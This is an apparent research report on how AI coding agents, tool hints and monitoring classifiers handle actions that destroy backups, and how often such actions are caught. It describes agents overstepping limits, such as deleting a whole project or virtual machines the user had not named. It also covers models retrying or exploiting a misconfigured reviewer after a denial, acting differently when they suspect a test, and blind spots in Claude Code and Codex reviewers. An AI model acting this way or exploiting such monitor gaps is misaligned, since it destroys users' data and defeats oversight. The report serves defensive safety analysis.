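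Parsing also allows more specific rules. According to *Codex CLI Rules Engine* (2026), a Codex user can allow Git commands in general but forbid `git push --force`, and the stricter rule takes priority.

For `rm -rf old`, a parser identifies the program as `rm`, the options as "recursive" and "force", and the target as "old". The software can combine the target with the current folder to get the full path, `/srv/shop/old`, then check whether that path is inside the project and whether it is a link to somewhere else. The link check would have been useful in the case of the Windows junctions. The software still can't tell from the path what the files are.

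#### Labels that the tool declares

Agents often reach files and online services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A server provides the tools, and a host, the application the user works in, runs the model and passes its tool calls to the server.

A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) describes four hints that a server can attach to each tool. A read-only hint means the tool changes nothing, and a destructive hint means its changes may remove or overwrite something. The other two cover whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a server leaves the hints out, the host should assume the tool can make destructive changes.

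If the agent deletes a folder named "old" with an MCP tool for deleting folders, a destructive hint on the tool gives the host a reason to ask the user first. But the hint belongs to the tool, so it is the same for every folder. If the tool runs any command the agent writes, one hint has to cover everything from listing files to wiping a disk. A tool that edits backup settings might have no destructive hint, even though it can shorten a retention period.

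A server can also mislabel its tools. During the community's review of the original proposal, Model Context Protocol (MCP) co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a flag it can't trust. The answer was to make every label a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. MCP's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

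Few tools declare that they are destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined the hints on 98,291 tools from MCP's official registry. Servers had filled in the destructive hint for 65.8% of the tools, but mostly for read-only tools, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. None of the four hints indicates whether a later action can reverse the tool's effect.

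Servers also tend to have hints on all of their tools or none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 194 servers that offered at least one tool. Of these, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits handle an ordinary tool call by default. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing, because the software either asked the user regardless of the hint or never asked. The two exceptions were Codex, which uses the hints, and Qwen Code, which has a model decide.

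Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 host applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. They estimated that if every host asked for approval of any tool not labelled as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to approve harmless tools in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%.

Guessing from a tool's name and description is a poor substitute for hints. Yao and colleagues used a rule-based program that looked for telltale verbs, descriptions, hints and confirmation steps. When they listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they found it had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Their definition of "destructive" includes sending messages and moving money, so the miss rate for deletions alone could differ.

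#### Rules that depend on arguments

The same tool can be safe with one set of arguments and dangerous with another. Waghmare and Sufi rate a tool call as safer if its arguments fit a narrowly defined harmless form, such as previewing a file edit without saving it. They argue against rating a call as safe just because it lacks an alarming word. For instance, a database query that starts with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

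A rule can also check the system's current settings. *irredux*, an open-source guard for coding agents, relies on a companion program that rates deleting a file from Amazon S3 as reversible if the bucket keeps old versions, and irreversible if it doesn't. Such a rule must also check whether the request names a version, because deleting a named version is permanent.

The guard in irredux saves a copy of the project's files before the agent acts, then asks the user only about actions that the copy can't reverse. It lets `rm -rf build/` run without a prompt but asks about a force-push to the main branch. It would probably let `rm -rf old` run without a prompt too, if "old" is inside the project. This is reasonable if the saved copy includes the backups, but irredux leaves out files that Git ignores, and developers often tell Git to ignore large database files. The copy might therefore lack the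 only three backups, and the user couldn't restore them from it.

A rule from the shop owner protecting everything in `/srv/backups` wouldn't cover these backups, which are stored elsewhere. Checking file types would work better. Elastic's *Third-party Backup Files Deleted via Unexpected Process* raises an alert when a program that isn't part of the backup software deletes a backup file. A similar check before the deletion could identify the files in "old" as backups, if they have a recognisable type. However, Elastic lists disk cleanup, which is the agent's task here, as a source of false positives. The check also wouldn't show whether these were the only backups.

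#### A model that reads the request and the command

A second model can use information that a fixed rule can't. If the owner wrote "free up space but keep the backups", the model can compare that instruction with the proposed command. If the agent listed the folder's contents earlier, the model may be able to identify the files as backups from names such as `shop-2026-12-01.dump`.

If the agent never listed the folder's contents, the second model can judge the folder only by its name, and "old" suggests clutter. A model that evaluates a command's meaning could therefore approve this deletion, while a list that blocks every `rm -rf` would stop it.

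*The Agentic Blast Radius* describes a similar mistake from April 2026. A Codex agent was rewriting a project in another programming language and judged the new version complete enough to start cleaning up. The model that Codex uses to review commands approved the deletion, and the user lost the whole project. Judging the command correctly required knowing whether the rewrite was finished.

Models that review an agent's actions miss some dangerous ones and block some harmless ones, and their behaviour can change when their instructions change. In July 2026 OpenAI reversed a Codex update that had changed the reviewer's policy.

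### Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi have made the most detailed attempt to rate tools by whether an agent can undo their effects. They drafted ratings for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, using the five tiers of their scheme, which they call classes:

| Class | What it means | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | 31 |
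| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

If a tool has no rating and no trusted hints, the software puts it in R4.

#### Comparison with MCP hints

Waghmare and Sufi compared their ratings with the MCP hints for the 481 tools where they could find both. They converted a read-only hint to R0 and assigned R4 to tools that change outside systems. The remaining tools got R3 if their hints marked them as destructive and R1 if not.

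The results differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a stricter rating for 85 of them and a more lenient one for 33. This is partly because no combination of hints produces R2, since the hints can't express that a further action makes up for the first.

For 61 tools, using the hints instead of Waghmare and Sufi's ratings would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. The agent could run 20 of these tools without the approval that the ratings require, and it would have to ask before running the other 41, which the ratings let it run freely.

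Waghmare and Sufi's own ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance, so these differences aren't error rates. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of AI suggestions. Even so, only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the drafts, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

Disagreement was greatest for R1, the class that relies on exact restoration. Sufi rated 30 of the 31 tools in that class more strictly. Some differences came from unsettled questions, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders may have noticed the change. Until people agree on those questions, a "restorable" label is weak grounds for letting an agent act alone.

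#### Rule checks

Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of the rules that lower a rating for certain arguments, and the software gave the expected answer every time. They derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows the rules as written.

They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs. Their software would have asked about the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that asks about every write. All of the improvement came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data, so this result reveals little about protecting backups.

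#### Testing the undo commands

Their most useful experiments for this purpose tested whether undo commands work. They ran six Git and database tools in 16 situations, with two sets of test data for each. The database was SQLite, a small system that keeps its data in a single file.

| Action | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to Git | Soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and keeps the files | Everything they measured came back |
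| Committing to finish a merge | Soft reset | Git lost its record of the merge |
| Committing, after which a colleague commits too | Soft reset | The branch lost the colleague's commit and kept the agent's |
| Unstaging a partly staged file | Staging the file again | Git staged the newer contents instead of the original ones |
| Creating a database table | Dropping the table | The original state came back, apart from a leftover internal table in one setup |
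| Creating a table, after which someone adds a row | Dropping the table | The new row was gone |
| Updating a database row | The database's rollback command | It failed, because the update was already final |

The merge result contradicts the draft R1 rating for the commit tool. Git keeps files that record which branch it is merging. The soft reset restored the project's files and staged contents but not these merge records, so the next commit would have looked like an ordinary change instead of a merge.

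When someone had added a row to the new table, dropping the table still returned the database exactly to its starting state. Software that compared the database before and after would have reported a successful recovery, even though the undo had destroyed the added row. Waghmare and Sufi avoided this by checking for later changes before undoing anything and stopping if they found any. To undo a change to a single row, they saved the old value and restored it only if nobody had changed the row since.

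They found a similar problem with closing a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but the box came back empty in Safari, so a single rating for "close tab" can't be right for all three browsers.

All of these tests used small local examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims. They show that an undo command can fail, but not how often it would fail in real use.

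### What the text of a command leaves out

The command `rm -rf old` is identical whether the folder holds the shop's only backups or duplicates of files stored in three other places. A command that deletes an original may also delete its backups, even if they don't appear in the command, as in the PocketOS case. A rule written specifically for Railway could have accounted for this, but it would have become outdated when Railway changed how deletion works.

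Retention changes are also hard to judge because the deletion happens later. Suppose a service has 30 daily backups, and an agent cuts the retention period from 30 days to seven. The command itself deletes nothing, but the service later removes about 23 backups on its own schedule, perhaps after the agent has finished. Software that checks only the agent's commands never receives a delete request to block. To recognise the danger when the agent changes the setting, it has to compare the new retention period with the ages of the existing backups.

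### Looking up the remaining copies

A lookup before the command runs could supply the missing information. It would need to do the following:

1. Find the actual target by following links and filling in any variables.
2. Identify what the target is a copy of, and which backups the service would delete along with it.
3. List the other backups of the same data, with their ages and expiry dates.
4. Check who can delete each one, and whether the agent's own credentials are enough.
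5. Work out which backups would be left after the action, including any that would soon expire.

For the folder called "old", the result could be completely different at two shops:

| | Shop with no other backups | Shop with nightly cloud backups |
|---|---|---|
| Backups in "old" | 3, the newest from yesterday | 3, the newest from yesterday |
| Backups elsewhere | None | 30, in a separate account |
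| Can the agent delete those? | There are none | No |
| Newest backup after the deletion | None | Last night's |
| Sensible response | Ask the owner | Run the command |

The lookup would therefore catch the dangerous deletion and prevent some unnecessary prompts. It would also make the remaining prompts more useful, because the owner learns much more from "This deletes the last three backups of the shop database" than from "Allow `rm -rf old`?"

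Parts of this already exist, including Waghmare and Sufi's check for a saved copy. *Revoco*, the companion program behind irredux, plans how to reverse an action before the action runs. According to Model Context Protocol, a working group is considering whether hosts should evaluate some hints while the agent is running, so that a hint could depend on the current situation.

Backups are easiest to look up in the cloud, where backup services generally record each backup's source and expiry date. A personal computer usually has no such record for files that someone copied by hand. Software could search for identical files, but backups from different days aren't identical, so it could miss a usable older copy. A simple remedy is for the owner to keep a list of which folders hold backups and what each one backs up.

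The live database shouldn't count as one of the remaining copies. If someone has dropped a table by mistake, the database still exists and appears normal in a list, but the only copy of that table's rows may be in the backup that the agent is trying to delete.

A listed backup may also be unusable, for example because someone has deleted its encryption key. The date of its last successful test restore would be better evidence that it works than its presence on a list. Conversely, a provider may hold copies that the customer can't see, as AWS did for DataTalks.Club. The lookup would then be too cautious, which is safer than relying on a backup that can't be restored.

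Timing can also cause mistakes. Two cleanup agents might each find the same two backups, conclude that one is spare, and delete different ones, leaving none. To prevent this, the software would have to handle deletions one at a time and check which backups remain immediately before each one.

The lookup also needs permission to list backups in every account that might hold one. Giving the agent such broad access would weaken the separation that protects those backups. The software around the agent could instead use its own credentials, with permission to list backups but not change them. If it can't determine whether another backup exists, it should treat the target as the last one. irredux similarly ranks an action of unknown reversibility above one known to be irreversible.

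## How often are such actions caught, and how often do agents attempt them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how often agents attempt dangerous actions in general and how often those actions are caught, but not for actions that destroy means of recovery. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 83% of a small set of real dangerous actions, and OpenAI's blocked 90% of a synthetic set. Serious attempts seem to be rare. In one OpenAI simulation of coding work, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in about one task in 740 for one 2026 model and one in 1,600 for its successor.

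### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's manual approval prompts. Anthropic worries that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. But most prompts are probably about harmless commands, so users could accept 93% of prompts whether or not they catch the dangerous actions. The figure therefore doesn't provide a human catch rate to compare with the classifier's.

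In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check by the classifier. Anthropic's reason is that people can review project edits through version control. This assumes the edits can be undone, which isn't true if the project doesn't use Git or the agent overwrites uncommitted work. Shell commands, which include most deletions and force-pushes, go to the classifier unless a user's rule allows them.

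The classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. A quick check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
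| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions let through (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly two and a half times as many overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. That trade is reasonable for most commands but less attractive for deleting a backup, because a false alarm usually leads to one retry, while a missed deletion could remove the last copy.

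The 17% is imprecise because it represents about nine misses among only 52 actions. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged afterwards. People often don't notice that backups are missing, so the set probably contains too few actions that destroy means of recovery.

#### Why the classifier missed them

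In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes a change to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording made the classifier worse overall.

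Putting backup deletion in a higher risk tier helps when a classifier overlooks the danger, but most of these misses had a different cause. Requests that lead agents to delete backups also tend to be vague. An agent may take "free up some space" as permission to delete old snapshots, although the user may not know that the snapshots exist.

#### What the classifier can't see

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. Anthropic reports that adding the removed material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

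Withholding tool output from the classifier could greatly weaken its protection of backups. If the shop owner's agent lists the contents of the folder called "old", the classifier receives the list command but not the names of the backups, so it has to assess `rm -rf old` without them. Anthropic says the classifier rarely needs tool output. That may be true of data leaks, since sending a password file to an unknown website looks bad whatever came before, but it is less true of deletions.

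Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks. It considers auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every permission prompt carefully, and advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files in chosen folders and run local commands without asking. It has to request permission to do anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

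*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how often auto-review blocks actions, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, the agent would have asked the user 720 times.

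In a test on real requests from March 2026 that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% is a rough false-positive rate, assuming the users were right.

The catch rate comes from synthetic cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Deleting an only backup would count as an irreversible operation, but that group has no separate score.

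Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases, while auto mode caught 83% of Anthropic's cases, which were real actions by agents that were trying to be helpful. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise, so the higher rate doesn't show that Auto-review is better.

#### A lower score when deletions count

A footnote to the results gives a better clue about deletions. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Auto-review denied 99.3% of cases involving running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included all categories, among them destructive deletions and data tampering.

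The added categories must have scored well below 90.2% to pull the average down that far. If they made up half of all the cases, and the rate pools every case equally, Auto-review caught about 81% of them:

0.5 × 99.3% + 0.5 × 81.1% = 90.2%

If they made up only a quarter, Auto-review caught about 63%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. This may well be right for deleting a scratch file, but deleting a last backup can look just as minor and could be allowed for the same reason.

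#### Actions that skip the review

Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, which were 93% of those in the illustration. If a developer keeps a database backup in the project folder, an agent might delete it without any review. Users can also create gaps. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside the sandbox. A Python script can delete almost anything its user can. Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad rules like this, though Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

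Agents sometimes keep trying after an action is denied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that began just after Auto-review had rejected an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither.

Each retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If Auto-review missed 9.7% of dangerous actions and its mistakes were independent, an agent that tried twice would have about an 18% chance of getting a dangerous action approved. Codex limits retries by stopping the agent after repeated denials.

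### OpenAI's tests of data destruction

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how a request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run `rm -rf`, `git clean`, a hard reset or a force-push.

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. For example, if a user corrects a price in a file while the agent is reorganising it, the agent finds a change it didn't make and may "fix" the file by restoring its own version.

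To discourage this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI also instructed Codex to ask the user about conflicts before continuing, and built a test to measure the effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on this test and on a harder one. In the harder test, the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without undoing the user's. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1:

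| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work while reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions, which the new training rewarded, but worse at preserving the user's work during a cleanup. Someone who saw only its score of 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions would badly misjudge how safe it was to ask the model to undo its own changes.

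OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports lower scores for the next generation on the main test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in the new comparison, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and the cheaper Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had stopped relying on extra instructions to be cautious and instead trained the models to be cautious. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored only 0.44 on completing a task correctly without overwriting anything they should have kept.

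These tests are deliberately difficult, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that Sol destroys data in 17% of ordinary jobs. They are still relevant to recovery because a user's uncommitted edits often exist nowhere else. But they measure whether an agent damages the only copy of something, so an agent could get a perfect score and still be willing to delete a second copy.

### How often agents attempt serious misbehaviour

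OpenAI also estimates how often its models misbehave in everyday coding. It takes past tasks from its own staff, stops each one partway through, and has the new model take the next turn. Another model simulates the responses from files and online services, so the test does no real damage. A monitor then rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Severity 4 applies if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI hasn't found a genuine case of severity 4 outside tests it built to check the monitor.

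The severity-3 rate was 0.01% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, both in simulation and when OpenAI's staff used it. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at high reasoning effort.

In the later comparison for GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Astra each took a turn in the same 54,218 tasks. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.135%) and Astra 34 (0.063%). These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 0.01%, because OpenAI had since changed its severity ratings and expanded its list of misbehaviours from six categories to 11.

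Astra had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol even when OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed awareness of being tested. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it might have behaved well in the full set of tasks because it suspected a test.

Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases. At that rate, a reviewer would miss about seven of Sol's 73 flagged actions and about three of Astra's 34. This assumes that every action reaches the reviewer, which is optimistic.

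#### The wrong virtual machines

One of Sol's real mistakes at OpenAI came after a user authorised it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 (simulated computers running on shared hardware). Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, the extra working folders Git can attach to a repository. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

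The user had agreed to a deletion, but not of these machines, so a reviewer that checks only whether the user authorised deleting virtual machines would approve the action. This resembles the consent errors in Anthropic's classifier, and it could happen just as easily with backups if an agent can't find "backup-2024" and chooses the one with the closest name instead. Anthropic's instructions for auto mode address this. In a similar case from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. Anthropic says auto mode would block that.

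#### What the monitor may underrate

OpenAI's rates depend on how well its monitor assigns severity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI checked an earlier version of the monitor against 21 real transcripts that staff had rated severity 3. The monitor gave them at least that rating 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time.

OpenAI then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test whether it would still detect that type. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or higher, but fewer than half at severity 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases at severity 3 and 4, so if the instructions don't mention deleting backups, the monitor might detect such a deletion but rate it too low for anyone to review.

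#### Simulated workplaces

In its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tested agents in simulated office software, including email, project management and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous and similar items were easy to confuse, but every task had a safe solution. Without instructions on when to ask for confirmation, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. With the confirmation instructions that users get by default, the rate was 0.0% for all four models tested.

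This suggests that clear instructions to ask first can prevent many deletions. The result is weaker evidence about backups, because an agent will ask only if it recognises that an action is consequential. Sol still had an overall failure rate of 8.0% with the confirmation instructions, mostly from unauthorised purchases, messages and data leaks.

### Anthropic's tests of reckless actions

Reckless actions were Anthropic's main new concern about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026, so it built two tests of destructive behaviour for the model.

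In one test, the agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It is short of time and can't reach a person for guidance. Another model simulates the system the agent works on. The agent fails if it does something destructive or gives up without looking for a safe solution. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%, a significant improvement over Anthropic's earlier models.

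Counting both kinds of failure is sensible. An agent that refused every task would never delete a backup, but nobody would use it.

The other test used real Claude Code sessions at Anthropic in which a model had taken destructive actions, such as using forceful Git operations, deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. Researchers cut each session just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each choose the next step. A third model judged whether that step was destructive. Both models took a destructive step less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6. The size of the gap depended strongly on which model's sessions the researchers used.

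Judging a single step works for a force-push, where one command does the damage. It could miss losses that take two steps, such as removing a snapshot's retention rule and then deleting the snapshot.

Anthropic also checked in automated tests whether agents disclosed serious destructive actions, and found no case in which the final version of Mythos Preview hid one. Disclosure is especially valuable when an agent deletes backups, because users may not notice on their own that the backups are missing.

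### Where a deleted backup would count

None of these tests reports recovery-destroying actions separately. If an agent deleted a backup and left the original intact, the result would either disappear into a broader category or not count at all:

| Test | What counts as a failure | How a deleted backup would probably count |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | An action that a user denied or someone later flagged | As one of 52, if anyone noticed it |
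| Auto-review, overeager cases | Data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | With all other irreversible operations |
| OpenAI's data-destruction test | Overwriting a user's changes or data | Only if the backup is among the files that the test protects |
| OpenAI's severity ratings | Behaviour that a user would strongly object to | At severity 3, if the monitor recognises what is gone |
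| OpenAI's simulated workplaces | Seven kinds of harm, including destructive actions | The same as any other deletion |
| Mythos Preview, simulated system | Disrupting other users or services, or giving up too soon | Perhaps not at all, since every service keeps running |
| Mythos Preview, real sessions | Forceful Git operations, deleted files and stopped jobs | The same as stopping a job that someone can restart |

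A good overall score could therefore hide a poor one for backups. Suppose four of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions had destroyed a means of recovery. The nine or so misses could include all four or none of them, and the published miss rate would be 17% either way. Two of OpenAI's results show such gaps. Auto-review scored lower once deletions counted, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored poorly on preserving a user's work during a cleanup.

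A low rate of attempts is also hard to interpret unless we know how often the agent had an opportunity to destroy backups. Most coding tasks give an agent no reason to touch a backup. Suppose only 100 of the 54,218 simulated tasks involved clearing storage or tidying a cloud account, and the agent deleted no backups in them. Statistically, the true rate in such tasks could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI doesn't report how many of its tasks were of this kind.

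A more informative test would present `rm -rf old` in two situations, one where the folder holds the shop's only backups and one where others exist in a separate account. The score would be the difference between how often the classifier blocks the command in each:

score = P(block | last backups) − P(block | other backups exist)

A classifier scores zero if it blocks everything or approves everything. Claude Code's classifier, as Anthropic describes it, would also score about zero if the user's messages and the agent's commands were identical in both situations, because its input would be the same.

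## How often do risk tiers for agents single these actions out?

Published risk tiers for agents rarely single these actions out. Of five schemes, two have a rule about rewriting shared Git history, as a force-push can do. None of the five mentions deleting backups or snapshots or emptying the trash, and none reserves its strictest level for actions that remove a means of recovery. Some have broad rules against irreversible deletion that may still cover these actions.

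### The count

The count includes schemes that sort agent actions into at least two levels and treat the levels differently. Two of them, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, are policies that companies ship with their coding agents. Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes are a research taxonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an industry framework for banks. The last is a practitioner's sample policy for Codex in *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026).

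For each scheme, the count looks at the published list of rules or classes, leaving aside supporting material such as registries and appendices. It records one of four results for each action:

- **Not mentioned:** no rule names the action, although a broader rule may cover it.
- **Example:** the scheme names the action as part of a wider rule.
- **Own rule:** the action has a rule to itself.
- **Top tier:** the strictest level is for actions that remove a means of recovery, and this action belongs there.

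| Scheme | Group | Rewriting shared history | Deleting backups | Deleting snapshots | Purging trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Product default | Own rule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Codex Auto-review | Product default | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Research taxonomy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
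| Hsu and colleagues | Industry framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Vaughan | Practitioner's proposal | Example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Schemes that mention it** | | **2 of 5** | **0 of 5** | **0 of 5** | **0 of 5** |

Of the 20 results, 18 are "not mentioned", one is "example", one is "own rule" and none is "top tier". Both schemes that mention rewriting history are for coding agents.

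The count is original to this report, the five schemes aren't a random sample, and someone else might classify a few cells differently. It leaves out several well-known schemes, including OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications, Singapore's framework for agentic AI, and the defaults of OpenHands, Gemini CLI, VS Code and GitHub Copilot. Including any of these could change the totals. Even if a random sample of five schemes contained no mention of backups, up to 45% of all schemes could plausibly mention them.

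The "top tier" result also depends on a strict definition. Waghmare and Sufi's highest class, R4, includes "unrecoverable destruction", so permanently deleting a backup could belong there. But R4 depends only on whether anyone can undo the deletion itself, not on what else the deletion makes impossible to undo. A looser definition that accepted any tier for irreversible effects would put "top tier" in their row for permanent deletions of backups, snapshots and trash.

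### Broad rules that may cover backups

A scheme can protect backups without mentioning them. Anthropic lists about 45 kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default, and three of the broader ones could apply:

- mass deletion on cloud storage
- irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session
- deleting or tearing down a "stateful resource" (something that holds data, such as a database) that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name

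The rule about stateful resources fits the PocketOS deletion, and another entry covers `terraform destroy`, the command behind the DataTalks.Club loss. In both cases, stopping the deletion of the original would also have saved the backups, so neither entry needed to mention them.

These rules are less certain to work when an agent deletes only the backup:

| Action | Rule that probably applies | What could go wrong |
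|---|---|---|
| Deleting all the backups in a cloud bucket | Mass deletion on cloud storage | If only one backup is left, deleting it may not count as "mass" deletion |
| Running `rm -rf old` on the shop's only backups | Irreversibly destroying earlier files | The classifier may not know that no other copies exist |
| Deleting a disk snapshot | Deleting a stateful resource | The classifier may see the snapshot as a spare copy |
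| Emptying the trash | Irreversibly destroying earlier files | The files already look deleted |
| Cutting a backup retention period from 30 days to one | Perhaps modifying shared infrastructure | The command itself deletes nothing |

Anthropic's Git rules are much more specific. Besides force-pushes, they cover hard resets, cleaning untracked files, and dropping or clearing a stash, which can lose more work than a force-push. They also cover amending a commit that someone has already pushed, since that leads to rewriting shared history. The documented list doesn't mention expiring the reflog or pruning unreachable commits, though these Git commands most resemble deleting a backup.

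Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before some Git commands and deletions, such as a hard reset or an `rm -rf`. It runs `git status` and passes the classifier a note of whether the project has staged, modified or untracked files. This gives the classifier information about recoverability that isn't in the command. If the folder called "old" were inside a Git project and Git wasn't tracking the backups, the check could show that there was something to lose. If the project were set to ignore the backups, `git status` would normally leave them out. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check for copies held elsewhere.

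### Which blocks a user can lift in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two kinds of rule that the auto mode classifier uses to block actions. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action even if the user asks for it. A "soft deny" rule doesn't apply if the user has clearly requested the action or someone has written an exception. Force-pushing falls under a built-in soft rule, so a user can authorise it in auto mode. The one built-in hard rule that Anthropic describes blocks data exfiltration (sending data outside the places the user trusts). To take an action that the classifier blocks, a user has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary permission prompt.

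According to Anthropic, to lift a soft block the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force-push. A vague request like "You can force-push" leaves the block in place. A valid approval normally covers one action.

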